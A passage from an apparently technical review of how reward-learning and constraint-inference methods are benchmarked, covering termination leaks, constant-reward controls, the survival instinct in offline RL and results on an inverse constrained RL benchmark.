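| TOPReward-32B | 93.6 | 25.3 | 16.0% |
| RoboFAC-7B | 20.4 | 37.0 | 33.8% |

TOPReward's score mostly kept rising while the video showed the task being undone. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, which was nearly perfect in both directions, passed only a third of the continuations. Some evaluators raised their scores when the robot tried to correct a mistake and did not lower them when the attempt failed.

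Real video adds camera noise, real physical contact and mistakes that a simulator's designers might not think of. Only a simulator lets researchers train a policy against the reward for thousands of episodes, compare it with one trained on the true reward, and measure the exact position of every object at every moment. Recorded videos cannot show which new behaviour a policy would discover to raise its score. Liang and colleagues conclude that a reward must be more accurate the more strongly a policy optimises it, and that none of the 27 evaluators is yet reliable enough to guide training at every step.

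### Settings tuned with the hidden reward

Benchmark results can also benefit from information that a real user would not have. Lee and colleagues tuned all of every algorithm's settings separately for each environment, and B-Pref scores algorithms by their true return or success. If researchers choose settings by that score, the hidden reward affects the result even though the learner never receives it.

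Tuning an algorithm's settings against the true reward can greatly inflate its score. Suppose 20 combinations of settings average 60% of the true reward's return, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best of the 20 will typically reach about 79%, but a user without the true reward cannot identify it and can expect only 60% from a random choice. This tuning also biases comparisons between algorithms, because an algorithm that is more sensitive to its settings gains more from it.

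Tuning on the sampler's return can even make the reward worse. On HalfCheetah, it would favour a budget of 8 million steps, which was the worst choice for relearners. Researchers could instead tune on some tasks and keep the settings fixed on others, or choose the settings whose reward best predicts a set of comparisons set aside from training. Users could also choose settings by testing predictions, but the drawer experiment shows that good average accuracy can hide a serious flaw, so the comparisons need to include tempting mistakes.

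### When a good policy is enough

McKinney and colleagues accept that many users want a robot that does its job and have no further use for the reward. If the policy only has to work passably in the environment where it trained, the user can keep the sampler and discard the reward. The sampler's true return is then the right measure, and it doesn't matter if a relearner fails. They object only to calling the method reward learning, since the reward is just an aid to training in this case.

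The objection matters once someone reuses the reward, for example to train a more capable algorithm or a different robot. A sampler also benefits from new comparisons during training, which correct the reward's errors in the places the sampler has just reached, while a relearner gets only the final reward. A sampler's score, however high, is therefore not enough to show that a method inferred the reward. Researchers also need to train relearners, or measure the distance to the true reward on a sample that includes bad behaviour.

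## Can an algorithm score well without inferring the reward?

The rewards that failed in relearning on PointMaze and HalfCheetah contained some information about the task. In simulated benchmarks, a policy can also score well with a trivial reward, which contains none, if the dataset or the rule for ending episodes steers it toward the right behaviour.

### One bit is enough on CartPole

In CartPole, a standard version of the cart-pole task, the episode ends when the pole falls. Suppose a learner has inferred nothing about poles and assigns the same reward $c$ to every step. An episode of $T$ steps then has a return of

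$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $c=1$, an agent earns 18.2 if the pole falls after 20 steps and 86.6 if it stays up for 200. Training on this reward teaches the agent to keep the episode going, which is the task. With $c=-1$, the agent earns −18.2 and −86.6 for the same episodes, so it learns to drop the pole as fast as it can.

The reward signs are reversed in MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and the episode ends when it reaches the top.

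| Constant reward | CartPole | MountainCar |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Keeps the pole up (success) | Stays in the valley (failure) |
| Negative | Drops the pole (failure) | Gets to the top quickly (success) |

According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for imitation and reward learning, a learner can solve both CartPole and MountainCar by finding only the sign of the reward. The designers supplied the rest of the information by ending the episode when the pole falls or the car climbs the hill. Real tasks rarely have such informative endings, so success on CartPole is poor evidence that a method would work on them.

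### Algorithms with a built-in sign

Some algorithms don't have to learn this bit. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability $D$ that a state and action came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent earns more reward for behaviour with a higher $D$. Researchers use several formulas to turn $D$ into a reward.

| Reward | Possible values | Value at $D=0.5$ |
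|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | Positive only | 0.69 |
| $\log D$ | Negative only | −0.69 |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$, the AIRL formula | Positive or negative | 0 |

Many implementations also assign a value of zero to the end of an episode. With the first formula, the agent therefore always loses future reward by ending an episode, and with the second it always avoids further penalties.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, tested how well an agent can score from the reward's built-in sign alone. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state and action, which turns the first formula into a constant reward of 0.69. On Hopper, where the episode ends if the robot falls, the agent reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's. Without demonstrations, it still outperformed behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's recorded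 actions. The documentation for the `imitation` library cites this result as GAIL reaching a third of expert performance without demonstrations, which is accurate for Hopper with the positive formula. Hopper normally pays a bonus of 1 for each step the robot stays upright, for up to 1,000 steps, so the agent could have earned most of its return without moving forward.

A fully trained discriminator can still be overruled by the sign. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another agent steps back from state 2 to state 1 once before it finishes. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of each agent's moves, so the best possible discriminator gives it $D=1/2$. The final move gets $D=2/3$, because it makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the other agent's. The step back gets $D=0$. With the positive formula and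 $\gamma=0.99$, the returns are

$$\text{expert: } 0.69+0.99\times1.10=1.78,$$

$$\text{detour: } 0.69+0+0.98\times0.69+0.97\times1.10=2.44.$$

The detour earns more reward, even though the discriminator correctly classified the step back as unlike the expert. The same problem appeared on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block in as few steps as possible. With the positive formula, the agent failed completely despite having 600 human demonstrations.

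The negative formula has the opposite effect. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) used it in gridworlds with $D$ fixed at 0.5. In the simpler gridworlds, agents learned to complete the task without demonstrations, because reaching the goal stopped the penalties.

### Correcting the end of the episode

Kostrikov and colleagues remove the bias by adding an artificial state that the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator learns a reward $r_{\text{end}}$ for this state from the demonstrations, as it does for any other. Ending the episode is then worth

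$$\frac{\gamma\,r_{\text{end}}}{1-\gamma}=99\,r_{\text{end}}\quad\text{at }\gamma=0.99$$

instead of zero. If the expert's episodes end early, the learner finds that ending is good, and if they never do, it finds that ending is bad. With this correction, the robot arm quickly learned its tasks from human demonstrations.

The correction doesn't remove the termination leak, because the simulator still ends episodes at the same revealing moments. On CartPole, a corrected learner only has to detect that the expert's episodes keep going. According to the imitation documentation, the correction lets all algorithms exploit the leak equally. This makes comparisons between algorithms fairer, but a high score still doesn't show that an algorithm inferred more than the reward's sign.

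The correction also works less well when episodes can end in several ways. In one gridworld, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. Jena and colleagues found that the corrected learner learned poor policies in such tasks, and that the AIRL formula did better. These tasks are useful in a benchmark because the end of an episode does not by itself show whether the agent succeeded.

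The AIRL formula isn't always neutral in practice. An untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so $D$ is low early in training. At $D=0.1$, for example, the reward is −2.2 per step. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that agents then often learn to end episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

### Fixed-length episodes

If every episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps, a constant reward gives every policy the same return, so the agent learns nothing from it. HalfCheetah already has fixed-length episodes, and designers can convert most other tasks by letting the simulation continue after the robot falls or reaches its goal. The seals project, a companion to the imitation library, provides fixed-length versions of many MuJoCo tasks. Christiano and colleagues also used fixed-length episodes in 2017, so that human feedback would be the agent's only source of information about the task.

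By default, the imitation library raises an error when users try to train GAIL, AIRL or a preference learner on episodes of varying length. Users can override the check, and the documentation lists some acceptable reasons to do so. If an episode ends when a robot falls but the robot's task is to solve a Rubik's cube, the ending leaks only a small part of the task. Researchers should still disclose the leak. Fixed-length episodes also slow down training, because the agent spends many steps in states it can't recover from, such as after the pole has fallen.

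Shin and colleagues made a version of CartPole in which every episode lasts 200 steps and the pole can swing all the way around. They recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions and used preference comparisons to teach three different behaviours from the same recordings.

| Behaviour | Steps per episode in the recordings | Steps per episode after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 23 | 111 |
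| Spinning it clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning it counterclockwise | 72 | 190 |

The recordings and the episode length were the same each time, so the difference between the three policies must come from the comparisons, and no constant reward could have produced all three behaviours.

### Diagnostic tasks

Small tasks designed to expose a single flaw can reveal within minutes whether an algorithm's reward has a built-in sign. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces a set of such tasks, including a pair called EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−. Both have three states. From the first state, the agent always moves to the second. From the second, it can return to the first or move to the third, which ends the episode. If it never reaches the third state, the episode ends after 10 steps.

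Every state has a reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. The best policy is therefore to go back and forth until time runs out in EarlyTerm+, and to leave as soon as possible in EarlyTerm−. An algorithm that builds in the sign of the reward does well on one task and badly on the other.

Freire and colleagues ran three public implementations of GAIL with 15 seeds each. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, and the third did the reverse. If researchers compared these implementations on Hopper, the ranking might mostly reflect the sign of the reward in their code.

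A version of Christiano and colleagues' preference learner matched the expert in some runs and acted randomly in others. It compared clips of equal length, and every step earns the same reward, so all the clips were equally good and comparing them gave no information. The learner therefore kept its random initial reward, which sometimes happened to be right. Reporting only the best run would have made this look like successful reward inference.

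An algorithm that does well on both EarlyTerm tasks does not rely on a built-in reward sign, but this shows only that it can learn whether the reward is positive or negative. Other tasks in the set test further abilities.

| Task | What makes it hard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | A shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a reward of −100 | A method that assumes the expert controls chance events did poorly, and a corrected version did well |
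| InitShift | The learner starts in a part of the environment that the expert never visited | Learners from demonstrations failed, and the preference learner succeeded |
| Branching | Only one sequence of ten choices earns any reward | Learners from demonstrations mostly did well, and the preference learner often failed to find the sequence |

The researchers mostly used default settings, so a failure may come from poor tuning rather than from the method itself.

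### Trivial rewards on recorded data

Fixed-length episodes don't help if the dataset already contains the answer. A learner that trains on recordings of good behaviour can do well by copying them, whatever the reward. When Shin and colleagues replaced the rewards in D4RL with zero or the dataset's average, they calculated how much performance the learner lost. With $G$ for the score with the true reward, and $A$, $Z$ and $U$ for the scores with the average reward, zero reward and random actions, the loss is

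$$\frac{\max\big(G-\max(A,Z,U),\,0\big)}{G-\min(A,Z,U)}\times100\%.$$

On the medium-sized maze, the scores were $G=134.6$, $A=30.5$, $Z=34.5$ and $U=44.8$, so the loss was

$$\frac{134.6-44.8}{134.6-30.5}=86.3\%.$$

On HalfCheetah with data from a medium-skilled policy, they were $G=4096.0$, $A=3984.4$, $Z=3898.3$ and $U=-285.8$, so the loss was only

$$\frac{4096.0-3984.4}{4096.0+285.8}=2.5\%.$$

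The learner, AWR, copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected. With a reward of zero, no action turns out better than another, so AWR copies them all with equal weight. On HalfCheetah, nearly all the recorded behaviour is running forward, while the maze recordings contain trips to many different places, and AWR cannot identify which one is the goal without a reward.

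Some rows of this comparison are weaker evidence than they seem. On HalfCheetah with expert data, AWR scored 467.8 with the true reward, about a ninth of its score on the medium data. The calculated loss is 0%, but possibly because AWR failed with every reward, not because expert data make the reward unnecessary. All the scores are also averages over only three seeds.

### The survival instinct

Some policies trained on wrong rewards do better than a policy that copies the data, so copying cannot fully explain their scores. To find out why, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They used 15 D4RL datasets for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with behaviour ranging from random to expert, and recordings of 15 Meta-World tasks. They replaced the true reward with zero, random numbers between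 0 and 1, or its negative.

| Dataset | Result with wrong rewards |
|---|---|
| Hopper and Walker2d, medium skill | ATAC and PSPI, two strongly pessimistic algorithms, generally did well and sometimes beat the true reward |
| HalfCheetah, expert | All five algorithms reached expert level |
| Hopper and Walker2d, mixed recordings from training | Generally worse than with the true reward |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert mixed | Worse the more the reward differed from the true one |
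| Meta-World | ATAC and PSPI mostly matched or beat behavioural cloning |

The algorithms in the HalfCheetah result performed well, so it is better evidence than AWR's result that expert data can make the reward unnecessary. But the effect depends on the algorithm. CQL, another popular offline method, almost always failed on Walker2d with wrong rewards.

Wrong rewards also produced policies that looked safe. Whatever the reward, ATAC and PSPI kept Hopper and Walker2d from falling for longer. In a preliminary test on recorded Safety-Gymnasium data like that in DSRL, Li and colleagues deleted every step with a cost and trained both algorithms on the rest. The agents never received a cost or a threshold, but they performed about as well as the best specialised safe algorithm on each task and had low costs on all but the circle tasks.

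#### Pessimism and data coverage

An offline learner cannot try an action to see what happens, so many offline algorithms assume the worst about actions that are rare or missing in the data. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a CMDP that nobody specified. If $\tilde r$ is the wrong reward and $\mu(s,a)$ is how often a state and action occur in the data, the problem is

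$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{\mu(s_t,a_t)=0\}\Big]\le0 .$$

The cost is 1 whenever the agent leaves the data, and the threshold is zero. If every policy that stays within the data is good, the wrong reward can do little harm.

On Hopper, the termination rule helps create this situation. Recordings stop when the robot falls, so the data contain nothing from after a fall. Li and colleagues also removed the final transitions of such episodes before training on wrong rewards. The agent therefore has to stay upright to remain within the data for long. In the medium-skill dataset, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length. The termination rule thus gives the learner information about the task through the recordings, even if the learner never interacts with the simulator.

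HalfCheetah episodes all have the same length, so this pattern is absent. Agents trained there with wrong rewards mostly did no better than copying the data, which is enough for a high score only if the data are good. Mixed recordings also weaken the effect, because they contain many ways to stay within the data and the agent needs the reward to choose a good one. A benchmark for reward inference should therefore use varied data, including plenty of bad behaviour.

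### Do newer preference benchmarks pass the test?

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung et al., 2024) introduces new datasets built from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite, because agents trained on wrong rewards can score well on D4RL. The main datasets record an agent's behavior throughout its training, so they include both failures and successes. The table shows success rates in percent after 500 comparisons. LiRE, the paper's own method, sorts clips into ranked lists.

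| Meta-World task | True reward | Standard learned reward | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-close | 93.4 | 10.3 | 51.5 |
| Button-press-topdown | 88.3 | 9.6 | 67.2 |
| Lever-pull | 98.5 | 50.5 | 95.7 |
| Drawer-open | 100.0 | 98.1 | 99.4 |

On the first two tasks, a poorly learned reward leads to a policy that rarely succeeds, so the score depends on the reward. On Drawer-open, the reward may be easy to infer, or the data may make the reward unnecessary. Only a run with a trivial reward could distinguish these two possibilities.

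*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopts these datasets and cites the survival instinct as a reason. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) also moved its main tests away from D4RL. It used 16 DeepMind Control Suite tasks, with recordings of an agent that explored without any task reward. On the four Walker tasks, five older methods each averaged between 233 and 254, while the paper's own method averaged 763. The benchmark leaves room for improvement, but the older methods' scores are so close together that a reward of zero might have done as well as they did.

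*Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) also test their methods on D4RL recordings, using preference labels that other researchers added. These labels don't change the recorded behaviour, so a policy may still do well without using them.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares five methods for learning a reward on 12 D4RL datasets. The reward models differed in how well they predicted new comparisons, but the policies trained on them reached similar overall returns across the datasets, equal to or slightly below the return with the true reward. These datasets are therefore poor at showing which of two learned rewards is better. The similar returns could mean that every method learned a good enough reward, or that the data made the reward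 largely unnecessary.

### Control runs

These results call for several control runs beside every learned reward, with the same data, algorithm, settings and number of seeds:

- A reward of zero shows how well the policy does from the data and the algorithm alone.
- A positive and a negative constant test for a termination leak. If either scores well, the ending rule may be doing the work.
- The learned reward with its sign flipped should make the policy much worse. If it doesn't, the score hardly depends on what the learner inferred.

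Results from Shin and colleagues show how much the first two controls can change how we interpret a score. The next table rescales their scores so that random actions get 0 and the true reward gets 100. The learned reward comes from their best method for choosing comparisons.

| Dataset | Learned reward | Average reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, small | 93.5 | 12.8 | 10.0 |
| Maze, medium | 86.4 | −15.9 | −11.5 |
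| HalfCheetah, medium skill | 103.0 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Hopper, medium skill | 93.6 | 103.6 | 83.4 |

The medium maze provides by far the strongest evidence of reward inference when the controls are included, even though the method's score with the learned reward was lowest there and highest on HalfCheetah. The Hopper result provides no such evidence, because a constant reward scored higher than the learned one.

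The right baseline is the best score among the uninformed runs. Li and colleagues instead measure dataset bias by the worst of their wrong-reward runs. Suppose a policy scores 100 when trained on the true reward, 90 when trained on a zero reward, and 10 when trained on the negated reward. Their measure would show little bias in the dataset, but a learner that inferred nothing could score 90.

A learned reward that clearly beats all the controls has captured something about the task, though it may still fail when used to train a new policy. The controls add little work to a comparison of many methods, because the zero and constant runs don't depend on the reward-learning method and researchers need them only once for each dataset and policy-training algorithm.

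## How is constraint inference benchmarked, and what have the tests found?

The main evidence for a constraint is reward that the demonstrator could have collected but did not. Most methods train a policy to collect that reward, compare its behaviour with the demonstrations, and forbid whatever the policy does that the demonstrator does not.

### Which constraint explains the demonstrations?

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied the formula behind most of this work. They assume that a demonstrator favours trajectories with high returns, otherwise chooses at random, and never touches anything forbidden. If $R(\tau)$ is the return of a trajectory $\tau$ and $C$ is the set of forbidden states and actions, the probability of $N$ demonstrations is

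$$P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N\mid C)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\tau_i\text{ avoids }C\}}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\tau\text{ avoids }C}e^{R(\tau)} .$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 0 if the trajectory enters $C$, so a single demonstration that breaks a constraint rules it out. Of the remaining constraints, the one that removes the most attractive alternatives has the smallest $Z(C)$ and therefore the highest likelihood.

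Suppose three routes lead to a goal, with returns of −2, −3 and −4, and the demonstrator takes the middle one.

| What the constraint forbids | Probability of the middle route |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24 |
| The worst route | 0.27 |
| The best route | 0.73 |
| Both other routes | 1.00 |

Forbidding the best route explains most of the behaviour, but forbidding both routes makes the demonstrations even more probable. In general, banning more of what is missing from the demonstrations makes them more probable, so a method that only maximised likelihood would ban all of it.

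Scobee and Sastry therefore look for a small constraint. Their algorithm forbids one state, action or feature at a time, choosing the one that removes the most probability without contradicting a demonstration. It stops when the next addition would lower the Kullback-Leibler divergence between demonstrated and predicted behaviour by less than a set threshold. In this example, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability in the table. Banning the best route lowers it by 1.09, and banning the worst route as well lowers it by another 0.31. With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm bans only the best route.

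In a 9-by-9 gridworld, a constraint inference algorithm produced more false constraints when its stopping threshold was low and fewer when it had more demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, its predictions matched the data closely, but many of the constraints it inferred were false. It also missed a real constraint, a ban on moving diagonally up and left, because an agent heading for the goal would hardly ever make that move. In a test with 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle, the algorithm correctly marked the obstacle as off limits but also marked three squares of free floor.

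Newer methods still infer false constraints in places the experts didn't visit. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) infers a shared constraint from experts with different preferences, one for grass and one for rocks. The method correctly marked the water that both avoided as constrained, but also marked several ordinary tiles that neither had happened to visit.

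### The training loop

A robot with continuous positions and speeds has too many states to test one by one. Malik, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of forbidden states with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$. Its output is close to 1 if an action is allowed in a state and close to 0 if it is forbidden. Training alternates between the policy and the network:

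1. A constrained reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the known reward, with $1-\zeta(s,a)$ as the cost and a cost threshold close to zero.
2. The policy runs in the simulator and produces trajectories.
3. The learner raises $\zeta$ on the demonstrated steps and lowers it on the policy's steps.
4. The loop starts again with the revised constraint, until the policy behaves like the demonstrator.

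Step 3 follows from the likelihood. With $\zeta(\tau)$ for the product of the network's outputs along a trajectory, $\theta$ for its parameters and $L$ for the log-likelihood per demonstration, the update direction is

$$\nabla_\theta L=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta(\tau)\big]}_{\text{allow what the expert does}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta(\tau)\big]}_{\text{forbid what the policy does}} .$$

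Where the expert and the policy behave alike, the two terms cancel. If the policy runs backward past a line that the expert never crosses, only the second term applies there. The network then learns to forbid that region, so the policy has to stop earlier in the next round. Malik and colleagues also add a penalty for outputs below 1, which has the same role as the stopping value and favours small constraints.

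Training a new policy after every change to the network would take too long, so the learner updates the network several times per policy and reweights the old trajectories to account for the changes. It collects new trajectories when the constraint has changed too much for the reweighting to be reliable.

In one early test, an agent earned 3 points whenever it drove onto certain tiles of a track. The expert drove laps, while an agent trained only on the reward moved back and forth on a single tile. The constraint learned from the expert prevented this. On HalfCheetah and Ant with part of the track blocked, the method and a simpler variant of GAIL both matched the expert.

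### The 2022 benchmark

Early papers each built their own tasks and demonstrations, so their results were hard to compare. In 2022, Liu and colleagues released a common benchmark with five MuJoCo tasks, two highway tasks and four small grid maps. On the grid maps, most methods inferred constraints that forbade more squares than the true constraint did.

| Task | True constraint | Numbers the learner observes |
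|---|---|---|
| Blocked Half-Cheetah | Position $x\ge-3$ | 18 |
| Blocked Ant | Position $x\ge-3$ | 113 |
| Blocked Walker | Position $x\ge-3$ | 18 |
| Blocked Swimmer | Position $x\le0.5$ | 10 |
| Biased Pendulum | Position $x\ge-0.015$ | 4 |
| Highway, speed | At most 40 m/s | 76 |
| Highway, distance | At least 20 m to other cars | 76 |

In each MuJoCo task, the reward encourages the agent to move toward the forbidden side. Half-Cheetah, Ant and Walker earn reward for distance covered in either direction, and moving backward is easier for them. Moving forward is easier for Swimmer. In Biased Pendulum, a cart balances a pole and earns 0.1 per step when it is right of centre, but 1 per step when it is at least 0.01 to the left. The best safe policy keeps the cart in the narrow strip between −0.015 and −0.01.

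The highway tasks use 3,041 scenes from drone recordings of German motorways. The agent controls one car and must reach its destination without colliding, leaving the road or running out of time. The surrounding traffic comes from the recordings, but the demonstrations do not, because nobody knows the exact limits the recorded drivers followed.

#### How the demonstrations are made

Liu and colleagues train an expert with PPO-Lagrangian, using a cost of 1 for every step that breaks the true constraint. They then run the expert and keep only the trajectories without violations until they have enough. This guarantees that the demonstrations are safe, but not that they earn the highest possible reward.

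#### The four methods

All the methods try to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's, but they use the result differently.

- BC2L trains an ordinary classifier to separate the expert's trajectories from the policy's and uses it as the constraint.
- GACL, the variant of GAIL, adds $\log\zeta$ to the reward. Forbidden steps then carry a huge penalty, and no constrained algorithm is necessary.
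- MECL is the method of Malik and colleagues.
- VICRL, which Liu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, learns a probability distribution over constraints instead of one estimate. The policy has to satisfy constraints sampled from this distribution, which makes it cautious where the data leave room for doubt.

#### The two scores

The violation rate is the share of episodes in which the policy breaks the true constraint. The feasible reward is what the policy collects before its first violation. If a robot earns 5 per step and first breaks the constraint at step 100, its feasible reward is about 500, however far it runs afterwards, so a policy can't raise this score by running through the forbidden region. But a low feasible reward can mean either an early violation or a policy that is bad at the task, so both scores are needed.

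### What the results show

The table gives the average feasible reward, with the violation rate in brackets.

| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Half-Cheetah | 3,478 (0%) | 870 (47%) | 3,025 (40%) | 3,806 (0%) |
| Blocked Ant | 7,214 (0%) | 11,956 (0%) | 8,546 (0%) | 13,670 (2%) |
| Biased Pendulum | 0.85 (100%) | 5.73 (58%) | 1.02 (73%) | 6.64 (39%) |
| Blocked Walker | 28 (0%) | 49 (0%) | 127 (19%) | 93 (7%) |
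| Blocked Swimmer | 578 (42%) | 142 (84%) | 64 (88%) | 191 (59%) |
| Highway, speed | −19.3 (14%) | −0.3 (33%) | 1.0 (31%) | −0.9 (24%) |
| Highway, distance | −17.0 (19%) | 3.8 (33%) | 2.2 (41%) | 4.6 (31%) |

VICRL has the highest feasible reward on four of the seven tasks, but no method is best on all of them, and different tasks support different conclusions.

GACL never broke the constraint on Blocked Walker, but its reward was only 28, less than a quarter of MECL's. A robot that falls over or stands still near the start cannot reach the forbidden region three units behind it. Similarly, GACL had the lowest violation rates on the highway, but its car often left the road.

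On Blocked Ant, the methods have similar violation rates, from 0% to 2%. Their rewards differ by almost a factor of two, but this may be due more to how well each policy learned to walk than to what each method inferred about the constraint.

On Blocked Swimmer, the methods broke the constraint in 42% to 88% of episodes, so none solved the task. GACL had the lowest violation rate and the highest feasible reward, although it uses the learned constraint in the simplest way.

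Biased Pendulum was even harder. A cart that balances its pole right of centre for all 100 steps earns 10 without any violation, more than any of the four methods earned. Each step earns at least 0.1, so GACL's average of 0.85 means it typically crossed the line within eight steps.

Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. VICRL's reward of 93 on Blocked Walker has a reported spread of 94. On the highway, the spreads for BC2L, MECL and VICRL are between 10 and 12, while their averages differ by less than 3. Liu and colleagues mark many differences as statistically significant, but each of their tests compares episodes from one trained model per method, and they then average the p-values over seeds. Such tests provide little evidence about whether a new training run would give the same ranking.

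### Violating demonstrations, noise and two constraints

Real demonstrators make mistakes, so Liu and colleagues made their expert take some random actions. In separate datasets, 20%, 50% and 80% of the trajectories contained a violation. On Blocked Half-Cheetah, violation rates rose and feasible rewards fell as this share increased. GACL and BC2L deteriorated most. MECL deteriorated least, but it also became much worse at 80%. This is to be expected, because under the update rule every demonstrated violation pushes the network to allow the forbidden region.

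Another test added random noise to the robot's motion at every step. On Blocked Half-Cheetah, the methods coped with noise of size 0.001 and 0.01 but not 0.1. Moderate noise lowered the violation rates of MECL and BC2L, apparently because it made their inferred constraints stricter.

In a highway task with both the speed and the distance limit, the learners violated constraints about as often as with one limit, but their rewards fell significantly.

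### Limits of the benchmark

Liu and colleagues chose each threshold by experiment, so that PPO without the constraint would break it often and PPO-Lagrangian with the true constraint would still do reasonably well. On the highway, they rejected speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s because the car was often already going faster when the scene began. They rejected minimum distances of 40 and 60 m because even an agent that knew the limit kept driving off the road to maintain the gap. The final distance of 20 m made the task learnable but somewhat less realistic, since the recommended two-second gap is 60 m at 30 m/s.

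The selection also makes constraint inference easier, because the reward always gives the agent a reason to violate the constraint. Many real limits matter only occasionally, so a demonstrator's ordinary behaviour reveals little about them.

The MuJoCo constraints are straight lines at a fixed position. Liu and colleagues point out that the learner still has to find the relevant variable among as many as 113 and then locate the threshold. But a limit behind the robot is easy to obey without knowing about it, because a policy that copies the expert's forward run never goes near $x=-3$.

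The demonstrations also suit the learners unusually well, because PPO-Lagrangian trains the expert and BC2L, MECL and VICRL use the same algorithm for their own policies. A learner with the right constraint will therefore tend to behave like the expert, which it might not do with a human demonstrator. On some easier tasks, the learners outperformed PPO-Lagrangian, so the expert missed some reward for reasons other than the constraint. The likelihood formula, however, tends to treat missed reward as evidence of a constraint.

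Liu and colleagues note that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to their settings, so some violations may also come from policy training rather than from incorrectly inferred constraints.

### Is the constrained algorithm necessary?

*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) questions step 1 of the loop. A Lagrangian policy maximises $r-\lambda c$. The algorithm adjusts the weight $\lambda$, and the learner separately adjusts the cost $c$. Doubling $c$ has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$, so a learner that can scale $c$ freely does not need $\lambda$. It can train an ordinary policy on $r-c$ and revise $c$ as in inverse reinforcement learning. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also examines whether ordinary reward inference can replace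 constraint inference.

Hugessen and colleagues tested this on the benchmark's five MuJoCo tasks, using its demonstrations and scores. Across the tasks, the plain version had a lower violation rate than MECL on most summary measures and a similar or higher feasible reward. An improved version also clearly raised the feasible reward. Most of that gain came from a term that keeps the inferred cost near zero on demonstrated steps, where a safe expert should incur none.

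The new method trains its policies with SAC and MECL uses PPO, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing $\lambda$. Results also varied a lot between seeds. A version of the new method clearly earned more feasible reward than MECL on three of the five tasks, and on the other two the uncertainty was too large to tell.

Hugessen and colleagues also repeated the test with violating demonstrations on Blocked Half-Cheetah. Their improved method and MECL both had violation rates near zero, even when 80% of the trajectories violated the constraint, while GACL earned no feasible reward. Yet Liu and colleagues had measured a 40% violation rate for MECL with demonstrations that contained no violations. The averaging method may explain part of this contradiction. Hugessen and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarter of results, so the score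 can leave out one failed run in five.

### Learning without trial and error

Training runs imperfect policies in the simulator, and they break the constraint until the learner has inferred it. This would be unsafe on a real robot. CF-KKT, the method that Zhang and colleagues also tested in mazes, replaces these trial runs with predictions from a dynamics model learned from the demonstrations. It changes the expert's actions at random and predicts the next 24 steps. If a changed sequence is predicted to earn more reward than the expert's own, CF-KKT treats it as unsafe, because an optimal expert would have chosen it if it were allowed.

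Zhang and colleagues checked this assumption against the true constraints of five MuJoCo tasks. Between 92% and 100% of the selected sequences contained a violation. On HalfCheetah, none violated the constraint at the first step, but 83% did at the last, because a change in motor force takes time to move the robot. The assumption would be less reliable with a careless expert, who leaves many safe improvements unused.

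The next table shows the number of violating steps per 1,000-step episode, averaged over ten seeds. As in the mazes, ICSDICE also learned from behaviour that could break the constraint.

| Task | True constraint | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant_ls | Forward speed at most 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| BlockedAnt | Summed speed of four joints at most 1 | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| BlockedHopper | Foot angle at most 0.3 either way | 110.6 | 17.6 |
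| HalfCheetah | Position $x\ge-3$ | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker_ls | Forward speed at most 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 |

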